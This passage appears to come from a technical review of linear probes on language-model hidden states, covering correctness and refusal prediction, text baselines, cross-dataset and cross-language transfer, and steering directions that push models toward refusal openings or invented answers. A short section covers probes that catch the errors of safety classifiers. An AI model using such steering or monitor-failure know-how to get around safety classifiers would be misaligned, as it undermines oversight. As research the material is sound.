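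The probe's average lead over the best text baseline was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei tested the Llama model on samples of 800 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, again balancing correct and incorrect answers. The probe led by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model and the probe's lead for it on PopQA was 5.8 points.

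Kazei suggests that the difference comes from training. Llama 3's developers taught it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and incorrectly, and the Qwen3 report describes no such step. This is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways.

The leads may also misrepresent Llama's hidden states. The table shows accuracy in percent with refusals removed, and guessing would give 50%.

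| Dataset and model | Questions per class | Best text baseline | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 355 | 75.9 | 79.2 | +3.3 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 102 | 61.6 | 82.4 | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 400 | 60.0 | 69.4 | +9.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 179 | 56.5 | 74.2 | +17.7 |

On PopQA, the two probes are only 3 points apart, while the text baselines are 14 points apart. This suggests that most of the difference in leads comes from the text baseline doing worse at predicting Llama's errors, although Kazei says that a weaker baseline doesn't explain the gap. Llama's baseline had fewer questions to learn from, which could partly explain why it did worse. Sample size is unlikely to be the only reason, because Qwen3-4B had about as few questions in the main comparison and still showed only a small lead.

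The baselines are also weak for this kind of question. PopQA's questions are about named people, places and works, and most names appear only once or twice in a few hundred questions, so a classifier trained on word counts can't learn which names are famous. PopQA includes popularity figures, which could easily be added to the baseline. A text encoder might also do better, since the one that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used on TriviaQA beat their correctness direction for most models. Kazei acknowledges that hand-made features probably understate what a text classifier could achieve.

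Llama's hidden states contain a good deal of information about correctness that a simple text-only predictor misses. It is unclear whether this is information about Llama itself or just a better measure of how obscure the names are.

The Llama results also show how a dataset can obscure a signal in the hidden states. On ConfabQA, Llama answered 80.7% of the older questions correctly and 0.2% of the recent ones. Text features alone predicted whether its answers were correct 91.8% of the time, so the probe could beat them by at most 8.2 points. It beat them by 2.4 points.

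### Telling refusals from confident errors

Kazei's probes did better than predictors that never see the hidden states at predicting whether a model would refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. They led by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama, because it refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed, which left little to predict. On recent questions alone, the Qwen probe led by 9.6 points, so it wasn't simply detecting that a question was recent.

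Kazei argues that we should expect refusal and correctness to differ in this way. A refusal is the model's own output, so the hidden states that produce it must contain some sign of it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts about the world, which the model need not represent.

The contrast is less clear with stricter grading. Kazei repeated the comparison between the probe and word counts, using labels from the model with web search. The probe's lead for refusals fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while its lead for correctness on all questions rose from 6.0 to 9.8, making it the larger of the two.

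Kazei doesn't test an obvious alternative to the refusal probe, the probability that the model's first token is a typical refusal opening such as "As". This alternative would probably work well, because projecting the last layer's states onto a single sparse-autoencoder feature that promotes "As" separated refusals from errors with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.944 for the probe.

### When wrong answers look wrong

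A probe applied to a finished answer needs to be compared with a baseline that also uses that answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small language models write the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, including its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

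They labelled the answers in two ways. The first counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference answer. In the second, two other language models judged each answer and agreed on 99% to 100% of them. The table gives AUROCs from transfer tests. The results with judges are for a 4-billion-parameter model, under a strict and a lenient standard of correctness.

| Labels | Ten answer features | Hidden states |
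|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient | 0.970 | 0.837 |

With the judges' labels, the ten features beat the hidden states by about 13 points, and combining the two gave no improvement. The models often failed by writing fragments or only half of the conclusion, so these bad answers were easy to recognize.

The keyword labels created a signal that had little to do with correctness. Under the strict standard, 15.7% of answers counted as correct with keywords but only 5.5% with the judges, so at least about two thirds of the answers that passed the keyword test were wrong. For example, an answer that copies out the premises may contain every keyword without stating the conclusion. The keyword label therefore partly measures the answer's length and wording, and any hidden state that encodes these can be used to predict it. The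 false signal also persisted under transfer, because long answers contain more keywords whatever the topic.

Even when probes read the hidden states before the model answered, four features that indicate difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe in transfer.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that this kind of experiment can't show that the hidden states contain information missing from the answer, though they don't claim that no such information exists. Only a small share of the answers were correct, and the wrong ones were often visibly incomplete, so the result provides little evidence about short, fluent errors such as naming the wrong film director. The ten features would probably be much less useful for those errors.

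### What output probabilities leave out

Even if a probe beats every text baseline, the model's output probabilities may contain the same information. The natural comparison is the logit margin for a question with two possible answer tokens, and usually the average log-probability of the tokens for a longer answer. In ConfabQA, the typical token probability was about 0.90 in Qwen's correct answers and 0.86 in its other answers, with a lot of overlap. Kazei doesn't include this measure as a baseline.

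Like P(YES), the logit margin can rank questions well even when the model gives them all the same answer. In a separate experiment by Villuri and colleagues, covered in a later section, the margin already contained most of the signal that a probe detected. Comparing a probe's AUROC with the accuracy of the model's answers would therefore exaggerate what the hidden states add.

Output scores can also miss a lot. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) studied three safety classifiers, which are language models that label chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. They trained linear probes to predict when a classifier's verdict conflicts with a written policy, then reversed the verdicts that were probably wrong. They also trained predictors that used only the classifier's confidence score or only word counts from the exchange.

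In all twelve comparisons, the hidden-state probes caught more of the unsafe exchanges missed by the classifiers than the confidence score did, by 9 to 49 percentage points. The classifiers were often confident when they missed something, so their scores gave little warning. In overall agreement with the policy, the score-only version stayed within 5.1 points of the hidden-state version and sometimes did better. Whether a probe looks worthwhile can therefore depend on the measure used.

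This is good evidence that the hidden states are useful, but it doesn't show that the classifiers detected their own mistakes. A probe trained on labelled examples of the policy can learn which exchanges violate it, while a single confidence score contains almost no information about an exchange's content. The word-count version had access to the content and still caught fewer cases, though a stronger text encoder might have narrowed the gap.

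### A test with misleading wording

Text baselines do well when particular words go with particular labels. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested what happens when the words point to the wrong label. Each of their three probes predicts whether an assistant would need to do one kind of thing to handle a request: look up outside information, process the information (for example, by calculating), or change something in the world (for example, by making a booking).

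Choo and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last prompt token, and chose the layers using separate validation data. On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time. Three predictors that did not use Llama's hidden states scored between 83.3% and 86.0%. One used word counts, another added short character sequences, and the third used a separate text encoder called E5.

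The researchers then wrote 220 requests with a misleading cue about one of the labels. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The answer is in the request, but the title suggests that the assistant needs to check live inventory. The table gives accuracy in percent on the label that the cue was meant to disguise.

| Label | Requests | Word counts | With character sequences | E5 | Probe |
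|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Needs outside information | 77 | 61.0 | 64.9 | 55.8 | 72.7 |
| Needs processing | 70 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 55.7 | 67.1 |
| Changes something | 73 | 79.5 | 76.7 | 75.3 | 97.3 |
| All | 220 | 61.8 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 79.1 |

The probe's lead on all three labels grew from about 8 points in the ordinary test to about 22 points in the misleading one (60.5% against at most 38.6%). The hidden states must contain information about the requests' meaning that these baselines miss. The probes still relied partly on wording, since their accuracy on all three labels fell by more than 30 points between the two tests. Three other models gave similar results.

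However, all three labels are facts about the request. Like answerability labels, they would be the same for any model, so predicting them requires no information about the model itself. The experiment shows that a probe can beat three text baselines by a wide margin just because the hidden states represent the text better. That advantage is useful for detecting unanswerable questions, but it weakens the case for self-knowledge whenever a correctness probe has beaten only simple baselines.

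### What a fair comparison requires

The baseline should have access to the same text as the probe. A probe at the last token of the question needs a question-only baseline, while a probe on a finished answer needs one that also uses the answer. Researchers should use the same training questions, labels and splits for both, and tune the baseline as much as the probe. If they test the probe on a new dataset without refitting it, they should test the baseline there without refitting it too.

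It also helps to measure how much the hidden states add to the baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that adding them to a word-count classifier for logic puzzles raised AUROC by only 0.014, with an interval that included zero, when the classifiers with and without hidden states were both given the puzzles' difficulty. Joining thousands of hidden-state values to a handful of text features can fail, because the fit may give the text features almost no weight. It is safer to compute the probe's score on held-out questions and add that score to the baseline as one extra feature.

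The test set should include cases that the obvious clues get wrong, such as obscure older facts or misleading wording. Pairs of items are also useful, because counting how often a classifier gets both right can reveal a difference that accuracy understates. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, a classifier on hidden states computed from the full prompt had a balanced accuracy of 0.659, and one on hidden states computed from the evidence alone was not far below, at 0.498. But the first got both items right in 21 of the 49 pairs, and the second in none.

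Confirming a small lead requires a large test set. If exactly one of the two predictors is right on 15% of the questions, the formula above gives an interval of ±1 point with about 5,800 questions.

The most important comparison depends on the probe's purpose. An engineer who wants to block wrong answers should check whether the probe beats the simplest alternatives, such as output probabilities or a small text classifier, on real traffic. To test whether a model has information about its own knowledge, the best comparison is a second probe that reads the hidden states of another model of similar ability and is trained on the first model's correctness labels. If the second probe predicts the first model's errors just as well, the original probe has probably learned which questions are hard.

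## Testing a probe on new datasets and on different kinds of error

A probe that beats strong baselines on one dataset can do badly on another with different questions, wording or typical mistakes. Sometimes resetting its threshold is enough to fix this, but its ranking of examples can also get worse.

### Why a threshold fails when the direction still works

Lavi and colleagues' answerability directions still ranked questions fairly well on new datasets after their thresholds had stopped working. One likely reason is that the hidden states all shift together. Suppose the new dataset adds the same vector d to every hidden state h, perhaps because its questions are in another language or format. The score becomes

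w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d

Every score changes by w·d, so the ranking stays the same but the old threshold is off by that amount.

A threshold can also fail because positive cases become rarer or more common. Suppose a probe is well calibrated on data where a share π of the cases are positive, and the share in the new data is π′. If positive and negative cases otherwise look the same as before, the correct score for each case is

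old score + ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

When the share falls from 50% to 20%, every score should fall by 1.39. A score of 1, which used to mean a probability of 73%, now means 40%.

Resetting the threshold takes few labels, but the gain in accuracy can be misleading. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes models that answer questions about videos, to predict whether they have seen enough evidence to answer. In seven tests, only 13% to 29% of the cases were "ready", and the old threshold was on average 23 points less accurate than the best one. Resetting it on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always predicting "not ready", so the reset mostly corrected for how rare the "ready" cases were. The AUROC in these tests, 0.65 to 0.76, is a better measure of what the probe could detect.

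### From one language to another

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* using questions with true or false premises. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, because OpenAI released it. The researchers describe this distinction as the model's knowledge boundary, but each question has the same label for every model, so their probes detect a kind of unanswerable question.

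Researchers translated the questions, fitted a linear probe for each language and layer, and tested each probe on the other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. At layer 19, the English probe was 89% accurate on English and 79% to 85% accurate on six other languages. At layer 3, the Chinese probe was 91% accurate on Chinese but 25% to 28% accurate on the others.

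An accuracy of 25% suggests that the probe put almost every question in the same class. The main results seem to use the original version of the dataset, FreshQA, in which about a quarter of the questions have false premises. If so, calling every premise false would be right about 25% of the time, and calling every premise true about 75%. The English probe's 79% on Thai and Khmer would then be only about 4 percentage points better than calling every premise true.

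Xiao and colleagues' simplest remedy is mean shifting. They subtract the average hidden state in the new language from the average in the language the probe was trained on, and add the difference to every hidden state in the new language. For a linear probe, this adds the same number to every score, so any gain in accuracy comes from correcting the threshold.

In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, mean shifting raised the average accuracy at layer 4 from 53.1% to 75.6%, but a constant guess would do about as well. At layer 18, accuracy rose only from 86.0% to 86.5%, so the threshold there hardly needed correcting. The method needs no labels, and averages from about 7,000 unrelated questions per language worked nearly as well as averages from translations. But if one language's sample contains more false premises than the other's, the difference in averages will partly reflect that, and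 the correction will be wrong.

Xiao and colleagues also fitted a matrix that maps hidden states in one language onto those of the same questions in another. With about 480 translated pairs, accuracy came close to that of a probe trained on the new language. Unlike mean shifting, the mapping can improve the probe's ranking of questions as well as its threshold.

A harder version of the dataset pairs each question with another on the same topic, in which annotators had flipped the premise. On this version, accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B peaked at about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The higher figures on the original questions may therefore be partly due to topic and class balance.

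### Wording, specialty and exam in medical questions

A new dataset usually changes several things at once, so a drop in AUROC doesn't show which one caused it. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to vary them one at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles. A question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in the style of a clinical note.

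The researchers asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct and read the hidden state before the model replied. They trained their probes on 400 textbook-style questions. For the specialty test, they trained new probes on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models.

| Test data | AUROC | Drop |
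|---|---:|---:|
| New MedQA questions, textbook style | 0.775 | – |
| New specialties | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| Patient's wording | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Colloquial wording | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.561 | 0.21 |

The drop for new specialties is measured from those probes' own baseline of 0.784. MMLU-medical is the medical part of a general knowledge test, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. The average drop across the three new styles was 0.095. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes are largely robust to changes in wording but not to a change of corpus.

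The comparison understates the drop from changes in wording, though. For each style, the researchers used the layer that did best on that style's test questions, while for the other exams they kept the layer that did best on textbook-style questions. When they also kept that layer for the wording tests, the average drop grew to 0.160, more than the drop on MMLU-medical. Only MedMCQA was clearly harder than a change of style.

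Part of the MedMCQA drop may also come from the rewriting. Turning 100 MedMCQA questions into MedQA-style patient stories, with the answers unchanged, left the probe's AUROC at 0.559. When Claude rewrote the answers too, the AUROC rose to 0.727. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones. Word count alone had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA questions, compared with 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers.

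Mishra and colleagues attribute the drop to the way the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers, and argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons. But a probe they trained and tested on MedQA's original answers, where length says almost nothing about which answer is correct, reached only 0.653. If that is the fairer baseline, the drop to 0.561 is about 0.09 instead of 0.21. Testing that probe on MedMCQA would settle the question.

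The probes had mixed success on 84 questions from real patients on Reddit. AUROC was 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B, but 0.606 and 0.542 for the two smaller Gemma models. Although the questions were real, Claude wrote the claims that the models judged.

Thresholds were much less stable than rankings. For Llama-3-8B, the best cut-off on the predicted probability was 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial wording. Some of this variation probably comes from using different layers for different styles, and from probabilities that were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Replacing the usual cut-off of 0.5 with the best one raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points, and this estimate is optimistic because the researchers chose the best cut-offs on the test questions.

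Training the probe on a mixture of all four styles raised its AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook style by at most 0.033. The AUROC of P(True), which needs no training, dropped by only 0.063 when the wording changed and matched the probe's on the two larger models. These results are a reason to compare a probe with P(True) on the new data as well as the old.

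### Errors that come from a strong association

Within one dataset, a probe may detect some kinds of wrong answer much better than others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about a subject, and that a model can be doing this even when its answer is wrong.

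Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association could lead a model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The same association could also produce a true statement. The paper's example is "studied in the city of", but Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so "taught" would be a better example. Because the model draws on the same association in both cases, its hidden states may look much the same for the true statement and the false one. By contrast, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland just because Portland is a plausible city.

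Cheang and colleagues tested this idea on 12,293 prompts, which ask for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they used attention, the mechanism by which a token's hidden state takes in information from earlier tokens. They ran the model once as normal and once with attention to the person's name blocked, then compared the two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

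½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The divergence ranges from 0, if blocking the name changes nothing, to ln 2 (about 0.69), if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. The researchers called a wrong answer "associated" if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

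The table shows how well five detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA-3-8B. The researchers trained separate probes for the two kinds, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers.

| Detector | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe on hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
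| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral 7B gave similar results, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the probe on the last token. The low scores on associated errors can't be due to a lack of suitable training examples, because those probes were trained on such errors.

Training the model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of this kind but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. That was close to its 29.5% refusal rate on prompts it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for those errors rose only to 33%.

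### Does the labelling help produce the result?

The labels sharpen the contrast. A wrong answer counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors by definition resemble correct answers in how much the model relies on the name. Any detector that responds to that reliance will detect unassociated errors more easily.

The cut-off probably also separates errors by confidence. Blocking the name can remove nearly all the probability from a father to whom the model gave 90%, but may not change the probabilities much when the model spreads them over many possible fathers. Confident errors will therefore tend to fall in the associated group, where a detector based on the answer's probability will perform poorly.

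The four types of prompt could also affect the probe's scores. If blocking the name has less effect on dates of birth than on spouses, for example, a single cut-off will put different mixtures of prompts into the two groups. A probe could then detect many unassociated errors by recognising the type of prompt. Scores within each type would rule this out, but Cheang and colleagues don't report them.

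They acknowledge that their labels guarantee some of the similarity in attention between associated errors and correct answers. As a check, they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which affected both groups in similar ways. This check is only partly independent, since corrupting the name's hidden states is another way to measure how much the answer depends on the name. Page views are stronger evidence because they show the same contrast without involving the model. A detector based on the agreement between five sampled answers also did worse on associated errors (0.62 against 0.84).

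The labels don't force a trained probe's AUROC down to 0.5 either. Suppose a probe could measure the divergence exactly, and half of the correct answers fell below the cut-off. The probe could learn that associated errors always lie above the cut-off. An associated error would then score higher than a correct answer in the half of pairs where the correct answer is below the cut-off, and in about half of the remaining pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. The actual probes scored lower than this, so the labelling doesn't fully explain their poor performance.

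Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, found a similar effect without using attention to label anything. They invented 20,000 people and trained small language models on descriptions of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as their birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ increased, every detector they tested, including a linear probe, became worse at spotting wrong answers.

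They then tested two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on ordinary factual questions. To measure how closely the entities in the question and the model's answer are associated, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. All the detectors did worse as this overlap increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap, out of five. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty, but the test with artificial surnames avoids that problem.

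*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates errors that a model repeats across samples from errors that vary. All four types of detector it tested struggled with the repeated errors, which were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Also giving the probe hidden states from a second model helped considerably, probably because different models often repeat different mistakes.

Errors from strong associations are therefore probably harder to detect, but Cheang and colleagues' labels probably exaggerate the difference. Their broader claim, that hidden states mainly reflect recall instead of truth, has weaker support. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so the hidden states contain some information that separates these errors from correct answers. That probe used only the last layer, whereas Kazei found that the signal for correctness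 was strongest near the middle of the model. The study also covers only two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one narrow kind of prompt.

### How the mix of errors changes the AUROC

Most papers report one AUROC for all errors together. If a single probe scores every answer, this pooled AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by how common that kind is.

As an illustration, assume that a probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones. With the numbers of errors that LLaMA-3-8B made, the pooled AUROC is

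(7,381 × 0.90 + 1,406 × 0.60) / 8,787 = 0.85

A reader who sees only the 0.85 would not suspect that the probe is barely useful for 16% of the errors.

The mix depends on whom the questions are about. For the most popular third of people, as measured by page views, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. With the same assumed scores, the pooled AUROC falls to

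(0.34 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.60) / 0.48 = 0.81

For the least popular people, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, which gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90. The pooled AUROC varies from 0.81 to 0.90 with popularity, even though the probe's ability to detect each kind of error stays the same. This assumes that correct answers get similar scores whether the person is famous or obscure, which may not be exactly true.

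Famous people probably make up a larger share of users' questions than of a random sample of Wikidata entries, so a test on such a sample may overstate how well the probe works in use. A builder can check this without blocking attention, by reporting AUROC separately for popular and obscure subjects, or for errors that the model repeats and errors that vary between samples.

### How rare unknown questions lower precision

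Even if a probe ranks questions equally well on new data and its threshold still fits, many more of its warnings may be false. Assume, again for illustration, that a probe flags 80% of unknown questions and wrongly flags 10% of known ones. If a share u of all questions are unknown, its precision is

0.8u / (0.8u + 0.1(1 − u))

When half of 1,000 questions are unknown, the probe correctly flags 400 unknown questions and wrongly flags 50 known ones, so its precision is 89%. When only 5% are unknown, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so its precision falls to 30%, although its recall, false positive rate and AUROC stay the same.

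To get back to 89% precision without losing recall, the probe could wrongly flag only about one in 190 known questions. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, and few of the probes covered so far rank questions well enough to keep both precision and recall high.

Cheang et al. and Mishra et al. both tested their probes on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, as many researchers do. Balanced tests are reasonable for measuring AUROC, but their precision and F1 don't apply to a system whose users mostly ask questions the model can answer. Anyone planning to deploy a probe should estimate the share of unknown questions in real traffic and use it to recalculate precision from the probe's recall and false positive rate.

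## Checking whether the model uses what the probe finds

An accurate probe may detect information that has no effect on the model's answers. To test this, researchers remove the probe's direction from the hidden state while the model runs, or add more of it, and see whether the output changes.

### What removing and adding a direction can show

For a direction v of length 1, the simplest removal subtracts the state's own projection onto v:

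h′ = h − (v·h)v

Removing the direction v from the model's states makes every state score zero along it. If the model's abstentions depended on that score, they should become rarer or less accurate. If nothing changes, the model may not use the direction, or it may hold the same information at another token or in another form. If the abstentions change, the cause may be general damage to the model, so researchers should also test questions that the removal ought not to affect.

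Adding a direction moves every state by the same amount, whatever the question:

h′ = h + αv

If the model abstains more as α grows, pushing its state along v can cause abstention. This doesn't show that ordinary differences between questions along v cause the model's ordinary abstentions. A large α can also push the state far outside its normal range, where a push in almost any direction might disrupt the answer, so pushing equally hard along random directions is a useful control.

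### Erasing answerability from the last layer

Slobodkin and colleagues tested removal on Flan-UL2 with SQuAD questions and no hint in the prompt. Their erasure method changes the hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting the label. They fitted it on training examples and applied it to the last layer at the first generated token.

After the erasure, abstention F1 fell from 50.1% to 31.2% with ordinary beam search, and from 65.4% to 32.7% with the relaxed beam search, which also accepts an abstention from among the runner-up answers. The erasure also did some harm on answerable questions, where exact matches dropped from 87.1% to 82.0%. The published scores for ordinary beam search imply that the model correctly declined about 33% of the unanswerable questions before the erasure and 18% after it, and almost never declined an answerable one in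 either case.

The model's abstentions therefore depended on something the erasure removed, but it is less clear what that was, because the last layer is so close to the output. The model's output scores are weighted sums of the last layer's hidden-state values, so removing everything that linearly predicts answerability also makes the average score for starting an abstention the same for answerable and unanswerable questions. F1 would probably have fallen even if the last layer contained only a tendency to abstain. Erasing answerability information at a middle layer would better test whether the model uses a separate representation of answerability.

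Almost all of the remaining abstentions were still on unanswerable questions, so some usable information must have survived, perhaps in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

### Adding the unanswerability direction

Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT at various strengths. At the highest strength, the models abstained on almost all questions, averaging 96.8% of unanswerable ones and 95.2% of answerable ones across the datasets. At the strongest setting in the opposite direction, they abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

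This is strong evidence that the direction can control abstention, but it is not an independent test, because the researchers had chosen the direction for this effect.

In the opposite setting, the models still abstained far more often on unanswerable questions. This may be because subtracting the same vector from every state, unlike erasure, leaves the differences between the states intact.

### Known names that suppress refusals

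Ferrando and colleagues used steering to test their sparse-autoencoder features for known and unknown names. Strengthening a feature for unknown names could make Gemma 2 refuse questions about well-known entities. Strengthening one for known names could make it invent facts about entities it would otherwise decline to discuss.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. On their account, features that amount to "can't answer" make the model decline by default. When it recognises a name, features for known entities suppress this default and it answers.

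This mechanism would explain confident errors about familiar subjects. If a model recognises Napoleon but hasn't learned which military academy he attended, his name can suppress the refusal without supplying the answer. Changing the entity features also changes whether the model answers, which shows their role more clearly than a probe score could.

Other models may instead answer by default. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B does, and that a cue such as a recent year triggers refusal. A search through 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features found several associated with refusals but none that marked wrong answers in general. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. This is only modest evidence that no general marker exists, because the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in these hidden states. Kazei suggests that whether a model answers or refuses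 by default depends on its training after the initial text-prediction stage.

### Different directions, the same opening words

Kazei also tried to turn Qwen3-1.7B's wrong answers into refusals, using three directions. One came from the probe that separates refusals from wrong answers, and another from a sparse-autoencoder feature that promotes the word "As". Kazei found the third by directly maximising the probability of a refusal opening. The directions were 50° to 81° apart. Two random directions in this space would be almost exactly 90° apart, so the directions in some of these pairs overlap only slightly.

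Kazei added each direction once, at the last prompt token, just before the model's output step. The table shows results for the probe's direction as percentages, with 30 questions in each group. The size of the push is relative to the average length of the hidden state.

| Original answer | Result | No push | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong | Starts like a refusal | 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
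| Wrong | Is a full refusal | 0 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct | Starts like a refusal | 0 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| Correct | Is still correct | 100 | 87 | 57 | 53 |

Pushing the hidden state along this direction almost always produced a refusal opening, but fewer than a third of the wrong answers became full refusals. A model can write "As of 2024" and still state a wrong fact. The other two directions levelled off at about the same rate, as did a control in which Kazei left the hidden state alone and forced the reply to start with a refusal opening. This suggests that the directions did little beyond affecting the first word.

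Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers. At 1.2 times the average length, 77% of the original refusals became wrong answers and 17% remained refusals. Suppressing refusals therefore didn't bring out correct answers already stored in the model.

Different directions can have the same effect. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the output score for "As" is just the first number. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) are 74° apart, but adding five times either one raises the score for "As" by 4, because they differ only in the second number, which does not affect this score. A real hidden state has 2,048 numbers, which allows many more such directions.

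Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a unique representation of ignorance. The effect still depended partly on the direction, because random directions did almost nothing when the steering vector was shorter than the hidden state.

A direction's accuracy as a detector is also a poor guide to its effect. Kazei fitted a second probe to hidden states taken from before the model's final rescaling step. It separated refusals from wrong answers about as accurately as the original (88.9% against 89.4%). But pushing along its direction at the 0.9 dose turned only 41% of first words into refusal openings, compared with 92% for the original. Another sparse-autoencoder feature, associated with words like "Sorry", was active in 97% of refusals, but pushing along its direction never produced an apology.

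Results for other models were mixed. In Gemma 2 2B, the push turned as many as 87% of wrong answers into full refusals, but only when it was several times longer than the hidden state. With pushes shorter than the state, the rate was 30% to 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. The test was unclear for Llama 3.2 3B, which gave too few wrong answers without refusing.

Kazei also pushed Qwen3-1.7B along its correctness direction. Pushing forwards and backwards had similar effects, and the few answers that changed were mostly to the same borderline questions. This makes sense because a correct answer requires a specific fact, which one direction is unlikely to supply, whereas a model can start any reply with "As".

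### When the probe and the answers disagree

In a 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in SelfAware with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second excludes the answerable questions. The model declined to answer 27.4% of those, so its abstentions had a balanced accuracy of about 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing. On the same scale, the gap between the probe and the model's abstentions is 49 points.

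Part of the probe's score may come from how the dataset was built. The answerable questions came from existing benchmarks such as TriviaQA, while many of the unanswerable ones are subjective or hypothetical, so a text classifier might do nearly as well. The model may also have been right to refuse some answerable questions, if it didn't know the answers.

A comparison among only the unanswerable questions is more informative. Those the model answered scored slightly further towards "unanswerable" than those it declined, by 0.35, where the standard deviation within each group was more than 1. If this direction drove abstention, we would expect the opposite. However, the abstention labels are rough, because a model with 3 billion parameters assigned them and the experimenters checked only 15 by hand.

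### Separate probes for the right answer and the chosen one

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states to compare what a model encodes with what it outputs. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose.

They then changed the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores matched the knowledge probe's. For a single option, suppose the knowledge probe's score is k, the prediction probe's score is p, and the prediction probe's weights are w. The smallest change that raises the prediction score from p to k is

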